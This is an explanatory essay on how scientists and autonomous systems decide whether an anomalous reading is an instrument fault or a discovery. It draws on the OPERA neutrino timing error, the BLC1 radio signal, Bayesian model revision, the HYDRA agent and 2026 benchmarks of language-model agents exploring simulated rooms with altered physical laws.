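Critics suspected that the beam was responsible for the early arrival. CERN normally made the neutrinos from pulses of protons 10.5 microseconds long, so nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino, and the team had to compare the overall shapes of two distributions. In October and November 2011, CERN sent widely spaced pulses 3 ns long so that the team could match each neutrino to its pulse. In the 20 usable events, the neutrinos arrived about 62 ns early.

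That test ruled out the statistical method as the cause. It could not distinguish faster-than-light neutrinos from a fault in OPERA's clock, because the same clock timed the new events and either one would make the neutrinos appear to arrive early again.

OPERA's timing system did have a fault. A satellite-timing receiver on the surface sent a pulse every millisecond through an 8.3 km optical fibre to the master clock. A badly connected cable let too little light through, so the voltage in the receiving circuit rose more slowly and reached its trigger level late. The underground electronics started counting 73 ns late, which made every neutrino appear to arrive 73 ns early.

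The team had measured the fibre delay by two methods, in 2006 and 2007, and got about 40,996 ns each time. In December 2011 the team measured 41,069 ns. After staff reconnected the cable properly, the value returned to 40,994 ns. The team also reproduced a delay of about 74 ns by deliberately misaligning the connector, which is good evidence that the connector was the cause.

An injected signal exposed another fault. When the team fed artificial pulses into the detector exactly 1 ms apart, the electronics recorded an extra 0.124 ns between them because the master clock's oscillator ran slightly fast. The electronics reset their count every 0.6 seconds, so the error grew to as much as 74 ns before each reset.

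The oscillator fault made the neutrinos look late and the cable fault made them look early, so correcting only the oscillator would have made the anomaly larger. Correcting only the cable would have left the neutrinos looking about 15 ns late. With both corrections, the original data gave an early arrival of 6.5 ns with a statistical error of 7.4 ns, consistent with the speed of light.

#### The checks from outside

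ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory as OPERA, recorded seven neutrinos from the short-pulse beam. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found that their travel time differed from light's by 0.3 ns, with a statistical error of 4.9 ns and a systematic error of 9.0 ns. Seven events were enough to separate the rival explanations because neutrinos travelling faster than light should have reached both detectors about 58 ns early, while a fault in OPERA's equipment would affect only OPERA.

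ICARUS shared OPERA's beam, timing link to CERN and surface clock, but it had its own detector and its own underground fibre, which staff had calibrated in December 2011. A fault in the shared parts would have shifted both results, so the disagreement pointed to the parts that only OPERA used.

The ICARUS team had also tested a consequence of the discovery without relying on any clock. Theorists had argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy by emitting photons and electron-positron pairs. ICARUS found no such pairs, which limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported.

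Old cosmic-ray data showed when the timing fault began. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) used 306 muons, particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere, that had crossed both OPERA and LVD, a detector about 160 m away. They were recorded over about 1,200 days. The time difference between the two detectors shifted by 73 ± 9 ns in August 2008 and shifted back after December 2011. This comparison couldn't show which detector had changed, but it was probably OPERA, because LVD's three separate clocks had stayed in step with one another.

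CERN sent short pulses again in May 2012. ICARUS measured a difference of 0.10 ns from light's travel time, based on 25 events, according to *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012). OPERA, with its timing repaired, measured a difference of 0.6 ns. All four experiments at Gran Sasso had found speeds consistent with that of light, according to results announced that June and described in CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012).

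### The candidate signal BLC1

Breakthrough Listen is a project that looks for radio signals from technology beyond Earth. In April and May 2019 it used the Parkes telescope in Australia to observe Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, for 26 hours. On 29 April the telescope recorded a signal near 982 MHz that lasted about five hours. The team called it BLC1, and Smith (2021), in *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, describes it as one of the most compelling candidates to date.

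BLC1 was less than 4 Hz wide, narrower than any signal from a known natural source. Its frequency drifted slowly, as the frequency of a transmitter on a rotating planet would. It also passed the on-off test, in which the telescope observed the star for 30 minutes at a time and turned to other objects for 5 minutes in between. The signal appeared in five of the observations of the star, and the search software found it in none of those of other objects.

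In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) first checked whether the observations away from the star were sensitive enough to detect the signal. Those observations were shorter, and their targets were bright radio sources, which together would have weakened BLC1 by a factor of about three, to roughly six times the noise. The team should still have been able to detect it at that level.

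The team then compared the drift with the motion of cars, aircraft, satellites and space probes and found no match. It observed the star again in November 2020, and in April and May 2021 with the original schedule and equipment, but did not detect the signal. These repeat observations did not settle the question, because a distant transmitter and a local device can both stop transmitting. *A Search for Optical Laser Emission from Proxima Centauri* (2021) included 29 spectra taken between March and July 2019 and found no laser light, but this was also inconclusive, because a radio transmitter can operate without a laser.

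The decisive test used data that the team already had. If BLC1 came from local electronics, similar signals might appear at other frequencies. A distant transmitter might use several frequencies too, but all its signals should vanish when the telescope turns away from the star. The team searched for signals that appeared at the same time as BLC1 and drifted in proportion to it, and found 111. The software had already rejected all of them because they were also present when the telescope pointed away from the star. Of these, 36 closely resembled BLC1. Another 27 had the same shape with the drift reversed.

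The frequencies of BLC1 and three of the lookalikes differed by multiples of 2.000004 MHz, which matches a type of oscillator common in digital electronics. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that BLC1 was a product of intermodulation, in which electronic signals mix and create new ones at the sums and differences of their frequencies. They also found fainter signals near 982 MHz on other days, including one that was clearly interference, recorded four days earlier while the telescope was observing another target.

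BLC1 passed the on-off test because its strength happened to vary in step with the telescope's schedule. Such a coincidence is much more likely to occur somewhere in a large search than for any one signal. If each of 300 interfering signals had a 1% chance of passing, at least one would pass 95% of the time. The software reported BLC1 and discarded the signals that would have explained it.

The team never identified the devices responsible. The evidence for interference is the shared shape, timing and frequency spacing, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the signal came from another star.

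### Moving the machine to expose the fault

A robot can test whether an odd reading is a fault or a discovery by changing its own behaviour. Control engineers call this active fault diagnosis, in which they choose the input to a system so that different faults produce different outputs. If the survey vehicle's motors might be warming its thermometers, the vehicle can switch the motors off and drift for a minute. The reading will fall if the motors are the cause and stay high if the water is warm.

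The method that Han and colleagues tested on a simulated spacecraft chooses its manoeuvre $u$ by the rule

$$u^* = \arg\max_u \Big( \sum_i w_i \,\mathrm{EI}(u \mid \text{fault } i) - \lambda P(u) \Big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of fault $i$, and effective information (EI) measures how far the test results expected under that fault differ from those expected from a healthy system and under every other fault. $P$ is a penalty for leaving the planned path. It is zero within a set tolerance and grows with distance beyond it. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much staying on the path matters compared with the diagnosis.

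With mild faults, random manoeuvres did worse than chosen ones, so movement alone was not enough.

EI and expected information gain can rank manoeuvres differently. EI adds up the differences between pairs of faults, so large differences between some pairs can hide the lack of any difference between another. Suppose three faults are equally likely. Manoeuvre A separates lens damage from the other two faults by ten standard deviations but leaves those two identical. Manoeuvre B separates every pair by four. The part of EI that compares faults with each other is about 67 for A and 16 for B, even though B is more likely to identify the right fault. Expected information gain would favour B, because once a test has clearly separated two explanations, separating them further adds almost no information.

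### What a test costs

The most informative test may take too long. Suppose leaving and returning takes the vehicle 30 minutes and reading the second thermometer takes one second. The vehicle should read the thermometer first. Leaving and returning then has an expected information gain of 0.40 bits if the second thermometer also reads high, but only 0.06 bits if it reads as predicted.

Even then, the half-hour trip may be worthwhile if the purpose of the dive is to find a vent, since the probability of one is still about 2.5%. Expected information gain does not account for the consequences of each mistake.

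Tests also take resources from other work. OPERA's short pulses made the beam about 60 times weaker than usual, so the experiment collected far fewer neutrinos for its main purpose. Test manoeuvres use up a spacecraft's fuel. Each water bottle on the vehicle can take only one sample. Some chemical analyses destroy the powder they measure, so a laboratory should make its X-ray scans first.

Events that do not repeat are the hardest case, because no later test can observe them again. The Breakthrough Listen team began observing Proxima Centauri again more than 18 months after BLC1. Sheikh and colleagues recommend observing with two telescopes at once where that is practical, because a signal from a source near one telescope would be very unlikely to appear at the other. Parkes and MeerKAT, a telescope array in South Africa, can both observe the star for about four and a half hours at a time.

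When a system has only one instrument, data recorded during the event may provide the only available test. Sheikh and colleagues note that keeping only small pieces of data around each interesting signal saves storage. If the project had kept only the frequencies around BLC1, it would have lost the lookalikes at other frequencies. The vehicle should likewise save its raw readings, motor activity and depth data from before and after a misfit, not just the readings that triggered the alarm.

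Repairs can also destroy evidence. OPERA's staff measured the fibre delay before they reconnected the cable. If they had tightened the connector during routine maintenance, the anomaly would have disappeared from new data, and only the muon records would have shown why.

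## When the evidence justifies changing the model

The survey vehicle has a lasting residual of 2.0 °C and some ways to test for its cause. Once the results are in, it must either keep its world model and blame the thermometer, or add a warm source to the model. Bayes' rule treats this as a comparison between explanations. The odds after a piece of evidence $e$ are the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable $e$ is under one explanation than under the other:

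$$\frac{p(\text{source}\mid e)}{p(\text{fault}\mid e)} = \frac{p(\text{source})}{p(\text{fault})}\times\frac{p(e\mid\text{source})}{p(e\mid\text{fault})}$$

### Starting from rates

The earlier ranking of tests assumed a 30% chance of a vent. A more careful calculation starts from how often each possible cause occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a thermometer develops a bias of about this size on one dive in 1,000, and a vehicle crosses an unknown warm source on one dive in 100,000. Either would make the high reading equally likely, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 against the source, which gives it a probability of about 1%.

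A second thermometer then agrees with the first. If the source is real, the probability of agreement is 0.95, because a plume might touch only one of them. If one thermometer is faulty, the probability of agreement is 0.01. The Bayes factor is 95, the odds become 95 to 100, and the probability of a source rises to about 49%.

That result assumes that the thermometers fail independently. If a tenth of faults are common-mode, meaning they affect all the thermometers in the same way, a fault produces agreement with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The Bayes factor falls from 95 to 8.7, and the probability of a source rises to only about 8%. However many thermometers agree, a tenth of all faults would still make them agree, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 10 and the probability of a source cannot exceed about 9%.

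A test that a shared fault would probably fail gives much stronger evidence. With the earlier figures for leaving and returning (80% if there is a vent, 5% if the thermometer is biased), the Bayes factor is 16, and the probability of a vent rises from 8% to 58%. Multiplying the factors like this is valid only if, under each explanation, the result of one test does not make the result of the other more likely.

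The probabilities also depend on which explanations are compared. Suppose the software has the wrong depth on one dive in 1,000, which would also make both thermometers read high. Including this explanation after the second thermometer's reading lowers the probability of the source from 8% to 0.9% and gives the wrong depth a probability of 89%. Physicists working on dark matter have the same difficulty. They can propose changes to several assumptions behind a failed prediction, but, as *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) notes, they can never be sure that they have listed every assumption.

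### Dividing the blame between theory and instrument

If a thermometer gives a reading that thermodynamics forbids, almost everyone suspects the thermometer. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* uses that example to criticise a statistical argument made in court. An improbable result counts against the hypothesis being tested only if someone has checked the other assumptions independently. Duhem showed that logic alone cannot determine which assumption to give up, but Bayesian philosophers argue that probabilities can.

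The Moon's motion speeds up very slowly, and in 1853 the astronomer John Couch Adams showed that the accepted Newtonian calculation explained only about half of the effect. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. In a 1979 analysis of the case, Jon Dorling gave the theory a 90% probability before Adams's result and the assumption 60%. After the result, the theory was still at about 90%, but the assumption had fallen to 0.3%. The assumption lost much more probability because nobody had a rival theory that predicted the observed value. If Newton had been wrong and friction negligible, that value would have been a remarkable coincidence.

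Michael Strevens (2001) isolated the part of the change that comes purely from learning that two beliefs cannot both be true. If $h$ is the world model, $a$ is the belief that the instrument works, and the two are independent, then

$$p(h \mid \text{not both}) = p(h)\,\frac{1-p(a)}{1-p(h)\,p(a)}$$

For the vehicle, $p(h)$ is 0.99999 and $p(a)$ is 0.999, so the world model's probability is still 99%, which matches the 1% for the source. If a check just before the dive had cut the chance of a fault to one in a million, the same reading would lower the world model's probability to 9%. A misfit therefore counts more against the theory when the evidence for the instrument is stronger. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied that Strevens's separation oversimplifies the problem. A reading can do more than refute the pair, for example when its value is typical of one kind of fault.

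The contrast between Neptune and the nonexistent planet Vulcan fits this account. According to *Evidence and Elimination* (2025), the extra hypothesis for Mercury's orbit needed a lot of fine-tuning and conflicted with other evidence, so it made the data much less probable overall. The rules of probability penalise such patches automatically. Suppose that a "fault of some kind" could shift the thermometer reading by anything from −20 to +20 °C. If the probability is spread evenly over those 40 degrees, each one-degree band gets 2.5%. A theory that predicted a shift of 1.5 to 2.5 °C before the measurement puts all its probability into that band, so a measured shift of 2.0 °C favours the theory by 40 to 1.

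Particle physicists reduce the problem in practice by testing the supporting assumptions separately. According to *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), the teams that searched for the Higgs boson used the same supporting assumptions for every theory they compared. They had tested some of these before the Large Hadron Collider existed, and checked others with the collider's overlapping experiments. They also accept a hypothesis only if it gives the data at least a set minimum probability, which stops them from choosing the best of several bad explanations.

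### When nobody knows whether the instrument works

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), treated the reliability of an instrument as something to learn along with the hypothesis. In their model a reliable instrument reports the truth. An unreliable one ignores the truth and gives a positive report with a fixed probability $a$. If $h$ is the prior probability of the source and $\rho$ is the prior probability that the instrument is reliable, then after one positive report

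$$p(\text{reliable}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{\rho h}{\rho h + (1-\rho)\,a}$$

If $h$ is 1 in 100,000, $\rho$ is 0.999 and $a$ is 0.1, a single report of warm water lowers trust in the thermometer from 99.9% to 9% and raises the probability of the source to 9%. The first calculation gave only 1% because it counted only faults that produce a reading about this high. The probability of the source therefore depends as much on how a broken instrument behaves as on how often it breaks.

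Bovens and Hartmann used the model to show that, when instruments are poor, two positive reports from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one from each of two, although scientists usually prefer agreement between instruments. Suppose an instrument has only a 20% chance of being reliable and $a$ is 0.1. Two positive reports from that instrument are 26 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. One positive report from each of two such instruments is only 12 times more probable. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive reports by chance, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

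The reversal occurs only if $(1-a)(1-\rho)$ exceeds one half, which means that the instrument is probably broken to begin with. It also requires broken instruments to give random readings. A biased thermometer repeats its error exactly, and a stuck one repeats a single value, so consistent readings are not evidence that the instrument works. The model therefore suits a flickering detector better than a drifting thermometer.

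### A bias and a changed constant

Some rival explanations predict the same data in every test that the system has run so far. Suppose the vehicle pushes a temperature probe into the mud. The mud gets warmer with depth, and the reading above the temperature of the sea floor is

$$y = \theta x + b$$

where $x$ is the depth in the mud in metres, $\theta$ is the warming per metre and $b$ is the probe's bias. The model has $\theta$ at 0.1 °C per metre and $b$ at zero, so it predicts 0.2 °C at a depth of 2 metres. The probe reads 0.6 °C. Either the ground warms three times as fast as expected, which would be a discovery, or the probe reads 0.4 °C too high.

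Even ten thousand readings at 2 metres would establish only that $2\theta + b = 0.6$, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Software that estimates both will still return a pair of values, but the priors determine which pair. Suppose the designers gave $\theta$ a prior standard deviation of 0.05 °C per metre and $b$ one of 0.1 °C. The two then contribute equally to the uncertainty at 2 metres, so the software splits the misfit evenly and reports $\theta = 0.2$ and $b = 0.2$. These values fit the data perfectly, but they are wrong whether the ground or the probe caused the misfit.

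Varying $x$ separates them. At 4 metres, a gradient of 0.3 °C per metre predicts 1.2 °C, while a bias of 0.4 °C predicts 0.8 °C. With readings $y_1$ and $y_2$ at two depths,

$$\theta = \frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1}, \qquad b = y_1-\theta x_1$$

The depths must be far enough apart to determine $\theta$ precisely. If each reading has a random error of 0.05 °C, readings at 2 and 4 metres give $\theta$ to within about 0.035. Readings at 2.0 and 2.1 metres give it only to within 0.7, which is too imprecise to tell 0.1 from 0.3. The simplest choice is to hold the probe in the bottom water, where $x$ is zero and the reading is the bias.

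OPERA measured its early neutrinos at a single distance, 730 km, so it could not check whether their lead grew with distance. The lead would grow if neutrinos travel faster than light, but a timing error would stay the same at any distance. A detector halfway along the beam would have recorded a lead of about 29 ns if the neutrinos were faster than light and 58 ns if it shared the timing fault.

Changing $x$ can distinguish a sensor bias from a real effect only if the bias does not depend on $x$. If the probe's electronics multiply every reading by three, the readings at every depth match those from a gradient three times as steep. The vehicle then needs a sample of known temperature or a probe that works on a different principle.

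### A term for what the model leaves out

Statisticians have a general way to admit that a model is incomplete. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding a discrepancy term to the comparison between a computer model and measurements. In its common form the equation is

$$y_i = \eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the model's prediction under conditions $x_i$ with physical parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random measurement error. The discrepancy $\delta$ is an unknown function, usually assumed to be smooth, that accounts for the model's errors. Without $\delta$, the fitting procedure distorts $\theta$ to compensate for missing physics.

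Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that the discrepancy can be confused with the physical parameters. Their example was a simple machine whose modeled output is $\theta x$, where $x$ is the effort put in and $\theta$ is the efficiency. The real machine has an efficiency of 0.65 but loses some output to friction, so its output is $0.65x/(1+x/20)$. For efforts up to 4, the best-fitting $\theta$ is about 0.57. Without a discrepancy term, more data narrow the uncertainty around that wrong value.

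Adding a very flexible discrepancy term removed the false confidence but did not recover the true efficiency of 0.65. An opposite change in $\delta$ can cancel any change in $\theta$, so many efficiencies fit equally well. The estimate came close to the truth only after Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added what an engineer would know about friction, including that the loss is zero at zero effort and grows with effort. Predictions within the tested range were good with or without that knowledge, but those outside that range were much less dependable.

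The discrepancy term can also hide what an exploring vehicle was sent to find. If the vehicle fits $\delta$ to its first pass over a vent, the fitted model will include a 2.0 °C bump there, and the residual on the next pass will be zero. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn about this problem in calibration generally, and they advise testing any possible physical cause the evidence points to before absorbing the effect into the model. The vehicle could store $\delta$ as a map and treat any large value as an open question.

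### Small changes before large ones

Revisions to the model differ in how much they disrupt and how easily they can be undone. The table lists five, from easiest to hardest to reverse.

| Revision | Evidence it needs | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the reading | A brief misfit, plus a separate sign that something disturbed the instrument at that moment | Easy if the log keeps the raw value |
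| Widen the uncertainty | Too many misfits, in both directions, with no pattern in place, time or conditions | Recalculate past alarms |
| Estimate a bias | The same error in different places and conditions, missing from an independent instrument or present in a reference check | Remove the correction from the data |
| Add a local correction | A misfit that returns at one place on separate visits, shows on instruments that share little, and disappears elsewhere | Delete the patch |
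| Replace the law | Misfits across sites, instruments and conditions, and a new law that explains the old data and correctly predicts something new | Redo every prediction and plan that used it |

Each larger change to the model needs evidence that a smaller change cannot explain. If a vent warms one patch of water, the model needs a local correction, but its equations for heat flow in sea water stay the same because they already allow for heat sources.

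A system that always prefers the smallest change may never reach the last row. Widening the uncertainty is especially tempting, and it can hide a vent just as overstated sensor noise can. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues caution that inflated uncertainties reduce sensitivity and make results harder to interpret. They describe a classification of uncertainties as good, bad and ugly. Good uncertainties come from calibration data and shrink as more is collected. Bad ones rest on assumptions about the measurement that nobody can verify, and ugly ones come from theory, for example when two approximate calculations disagree. Widening works well for good uncertainties but is a guess for ugly ones.

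The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished research programmes whose added assumptions lead to new predictions from those whose assumptions only protect the core theory. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) discusses this distinction alongside Thomas Kuhn's account, in which anomalies accumulate until they cause a crisis. A machine can likewise keep track of its corrections as they accumulate. If the vehicle has made thirty local corrections along one ridge, all in the warm direction, that pattern is evidence about the law or the map.

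Two practices from physics make model revision more reliable. One is blind analysis, in which a team hides the final result until it has settled on its corrections, so that nobody stops correcting when the answer looks right. Software can do the same by fixing its rule for estimating a bias before it calculates the corrected reading. The other is to test a revised model on data that did not prompt the revision. The readings that led the vehicle to add a vent to its model will agree with a vent, so the test needs readings from a later visit.

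### Agents that repair their own models

Research on "open-world novelty" studies how an AI agent can cope when its environment changes in a way nobody prepared it for. The US defence research agency DARPA funded much of it through a programme called SAIL-ON. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-developed example, HYDRA, which was built for three games. HYDRA plans with an explicit model written as separate rules, such as how a ball falls and how it bounces, so its designers can change one rule without changing the others.

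In one game, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it for 200 steps. HYDRA simulates its plan, carries it out, and compares the states it expected with the states it observed. The result is an inconsistency score,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma^i \,\big\lVert s_i^{\text{observed}} - s_i^{\text{expected}} \big\rVert$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. The factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight, because small errors build up over time. This is a residual test over a whole sequence of actions. In the cart game, a score of 0.009 or more starts a repair.

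The program repairs the model by searching through possible changes to it. The designers list the quantities that may change, such as the mass of the cart, the length of the pole, the force of a push and gravity, and set a step size for each. The program tries one step at a time, replays the same actions in the altered model, and scores how inconsistent the result is with what happened. It first explores repairs with a low combination of inconsistency and number of steps, and it stops when the inconsistency score falls below the threshold. The preference for few steps works like a prior in favour of small changes, and the designers chose its strength.

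Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier without telling the agent. HYDRA's performance fell to about 40% of the maximum and returned to about 100% in as few as six games. A standard learning agent, which had no explicit model and kept training, was still at about 40% after 300 games. In one run, HYDRA's repair correctly added 9.0 to the cart's mass and changed nothing else. When the team doubled the force of each push from 10 to 20 newtons, HYDRA estimated 20 or 21. When they quadrupled the force, its first repair was sometimes wrong, but it corrected the error in later games. An earlier version of the method appears in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023).

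When the team roughly doubled gravity, from 9.81 to 20 m/s², HYDRA kept playing well and did not repair its model. That is a success in a game, but an instrument sent to measure gravity would have missed a discovery. HYDRA's threshold for repair depends on whether the model predicts well enough to play, so a wrong constant can go uncorrected.

The other monitors also missed some changes. One used a neural network to predict the score of each shot in a version of the game *Angry Birds*, and treated a large error as a sign that something had changed. Its AUROC was 0.909 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but 0.528, close to guessing, when a storm pushed them off course. The game's object recogniser classified a new orange bird as a familiar red one, so it went unreported.

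In the cart game, HYDRA can repair only quantities that describe the cart, the pole, the pushes or gravity, not the sensors. If the sensor for the pole's angle developed a bias, the search could only change the physics until the simulated pole matched the false readings. The experiments could not expose this weakness because the team always changed the environment and never introduced a sensor fault, so an agent that attributed every mismatch to the environment would always be right.

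HYDRA also assumes one lasting change at a time. Mohan and colleagues correctly argue that two independent faults are much rarer than one, but a shared cause can produce two faults at once, and a real change in the world can coincide with a fault.

#### What followed

Later work has tested more kinds of change and other kinds of repair. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) combined eight changes to *Angry Birds* with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, and compared 11 artificial agents with human players. The humans did far better and adapted faster. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats novelty as dependent on what an agent already knows and can sense. Some new facts are irrelevant to the task, as the height of a lamp is to a robot vacuum cleaner. It is harder for a survey vehicle to dismiss new facts as irrelevant, since its task is to find out what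 is there.

The robot in Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, makes a local correction without changing its model. When its plan fails, for example at a door missing from the model, it learns by trial and error how to get past the obstacle and then hands control back to the planner. It can pass any number of such doors afterwards, but the planner's model still contains none. The robots in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) instead add uncertain hypotheses to the model and plan with them. In the paper's simulations, planners that could not expand their models failed consistently. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies how language-model agents adapt when the computer they work on changes.

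The system closest to the Bayesian comparison is Zhao, Li and colleagues' *EvoSCM* (2026). A language model keeps several rival causal models of what it studies. It chooses the experiment on which their predictions differ most and records those predictions before it sees the result. It then revises the models that predicted wrongly, changing numbers and formulas first and adding causes or hidden variables only if the evidence requires it. It checks each revised model against all the earlier experiments and rejects any that explains the newest result by contradicting an old one.

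On a benchmark of invented physical laws, EvoSCM with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 64% of the tasks within five attempts. GPT-5.5 without EvoSCM solved 27% and used about 30% more rounds of experiments. The benchmark scores how well a system recovers the law, so it does not test whether the system would suspect a faulty instrument. EvoSCM's structure would allow for that possibility, because a hidden variable can represent a sensor's bias.

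### The objection that the priors are invented

Critics of Bayesian methods object that some of these numbers have no basis. A manufacturer can count how often thermometers fail, but nobody can count how often a vehicle meets a phenomenon that no one has thought of. The "1 in 100,000" is therefore a guess, and the result depends on that guess.

One reply is that enough independent evidence makes the guess unimportant. The table applies the same tests to three different priors for the source, with the fault rate fixed at 1 in 1,000. The last test checks a water sample for vent chemicals, which it finds with probability 0.9 if there is a vent and 0.01 if not.

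| Evidence so far | Prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Prior 1 in 100,000 | Prior 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First high reading | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Second thermometer agrees | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| Misfit returns at the same place | 12% | 58% | 93% |
| Vent chemicals in the water | 93% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

The three priors differ a hundredfold, but after the last test they all leave little doubt about the vent. The choice of prior still matters a great deal in the second and third rows, when the vehicle has to decide whether to use half an hour or a water bottle. The first water bottle is worth using under all three priors.

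A system can also report the evidence without the prior. After the second thermometer and the return visit, the combined Bayes factor is about 140. The vehicle could tell its operators that a source is the better explanation if they think such sources occur more than about once in 140,000 dives. Geologists who know the region can judge that frequency better than the software's designers.

A program that rejects every reading outside a gate, as Hakuto-R's filter did, still has a prior, even if its designers refused to choose one. It acts as if the probability that such a reading is real were zero, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

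The objection is stronger when evidence cannot accumulate. An event that never repeats may allow only one or two tests, which leaves the answer close to the prior. The system must also estimate how likely the unknown phenomenon is to produce each possible reading, and that estimate is as much a guess as the prior. If the list of explanations omits the true cause, the table's 99% could belong to the wrong explanation, so the system still needs a minimum probability like the one the Higgs teams set.

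### The five-sigma rule

Particle physicists avoid stating priors by using a fixed threshold of five standard deviations (five sigma). Chance alone would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues explain that the threshold became the consensus after many anomalies, such as the pentaquark, disappeared.

The rule is so strict mainly because physicists look in many places. If an experiment searches 1,000 independent energy ranges, the chance of at least one three-sigma excess is 74%, even when nothing new exists. At five sigma, the chance is 0.03%. The survey vehicle takes 100,000 readings a day, so it would record a five-sigma high reading by chance about once every 35 days.

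The rule also leaves a margin for underestimated errors. If the true scatter is 25% larger than the designers estimated, a reading that looks like five sigma is really four, and the vehicle will record about three such readings a day. The same error would make a three-sigma rule useless.

A discovery can remain improbable even after a five-sigma reading. Suppose an unknown source could bring the water to any temperature between −2 and 30 °C with equal probability, and it has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000. A single reading at five sigma is about 10,500 times more probable under the source than under chance, which raises the source's probability to only about 10%. A six-sigma reading would raise it to 96%. The five-sigma rule therefore suits the Higgs boson, which physicists had good reason to expect, better than faster-than-light neutrinos, which they had far less reason to expect. Cruz-Martinez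 and colleagues cite a history of the rule that recommends setting the threshold by how plausible the claim was beforehand, with more than five sigma for extraordinary claims.

The main limitation of the five-sigma rule is that it protects only against chance. OPERA's measurement of neutrinos arriving early had a significance of 6.2 sigma, so an autonomous system that used five sigma as its only test would have announced the result.

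## How language-model agents handle unfamiliar physics

HYDRA repairs its model by a procedure its designers wrote. A growing number of scientific systems instead rely on a language-model agent, a large language model that repeatedly reads the latest data, writes down its reasoning and next command, and receives the result. Such an agent usually has no built-in residual test or set threshold for changing its model of the physics, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it notices a contradiction and what it does next. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly in simulated worlds where they knew the right answer.

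### Rooms where one law has changed

LongChang, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether an agent notices strange physics when nobody tells it to look. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated room that contains balls, boxes and, in some versions, coloured floor tiles. One version has ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 changes a single law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, gravity strengthens and weakens every six seconds, and in a third, two balls swap colours when they touch. The agent has up to 100 turns, in which it can push, throw, hold and release objects and design apparatus such as a pendulum. It is told only to explore freely and report what it learns.

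Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, grades each report against the hidden law and the record of the experiments. A report counts as a discovery only if it correctly states the law and the objects and conditions the law applies to, and the recorded experiments support every claim. The team tested 12 models: GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude-Opus-5, Gemini-3.7-Flash, Grok-4.7, Kimi-K3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-Flash, and two each from the GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6 families. GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered rooms (16.7%). The other 11 models made none.

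The agents' reports were rarely both correct and supported by evidence. The experiments supported 97.6% of GPT-6-Astra's reports, but only 19.0% stated the full law. One report established that two red balls attract each other, but not how the force changes with distance or whether other red balls attract too. Claude-Opus-5 stated the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate evidence. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would have scored the two models almost equally.

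Two runs in the same room show how an agent can notice an anomaly and still miss the law behind it. In this room a hidden force drives the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. Both agents saw the red ball start moving by itself. GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay before the ball restarted, checked whether pushing the blue ball would reset the delay, and found the law. Gemini-3.7-Flash carried on with its planned tests and never examined the motion, although it had plenty of turns left. On average it stopped after 11 of its 100 turns.

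A residual test would have flagged the ball's restart, since a resting ball should stay at rest, but Gemini-3.7-Flash had already recorded the motion. It lacked a reason to change its plan when it observed something unexpected. The survey vehicle would make the same mistake if it logged the 6.0 °C reading and continued along its track.

Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6-Astra that the room might have altered laws, asked it to find them, and gave it a clue specific to each room. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, and it needed fewer turns. The increase was only five discoveries in 42 runs, which could be due to chance. Even with a clue, it missed the full law in 69% of its runs, so failing to notice the altered laws explains only some of its failures. The clues were also accurate, whereas an outside explanation may be wrong.

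Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help GPT-6-Astra, which still stopped after about 40 turns and made slightly fewer discoveries. Its discovery rate fell from 16.7% to 4.8% when it could not build apparatus, though this is a difference of only five runs.

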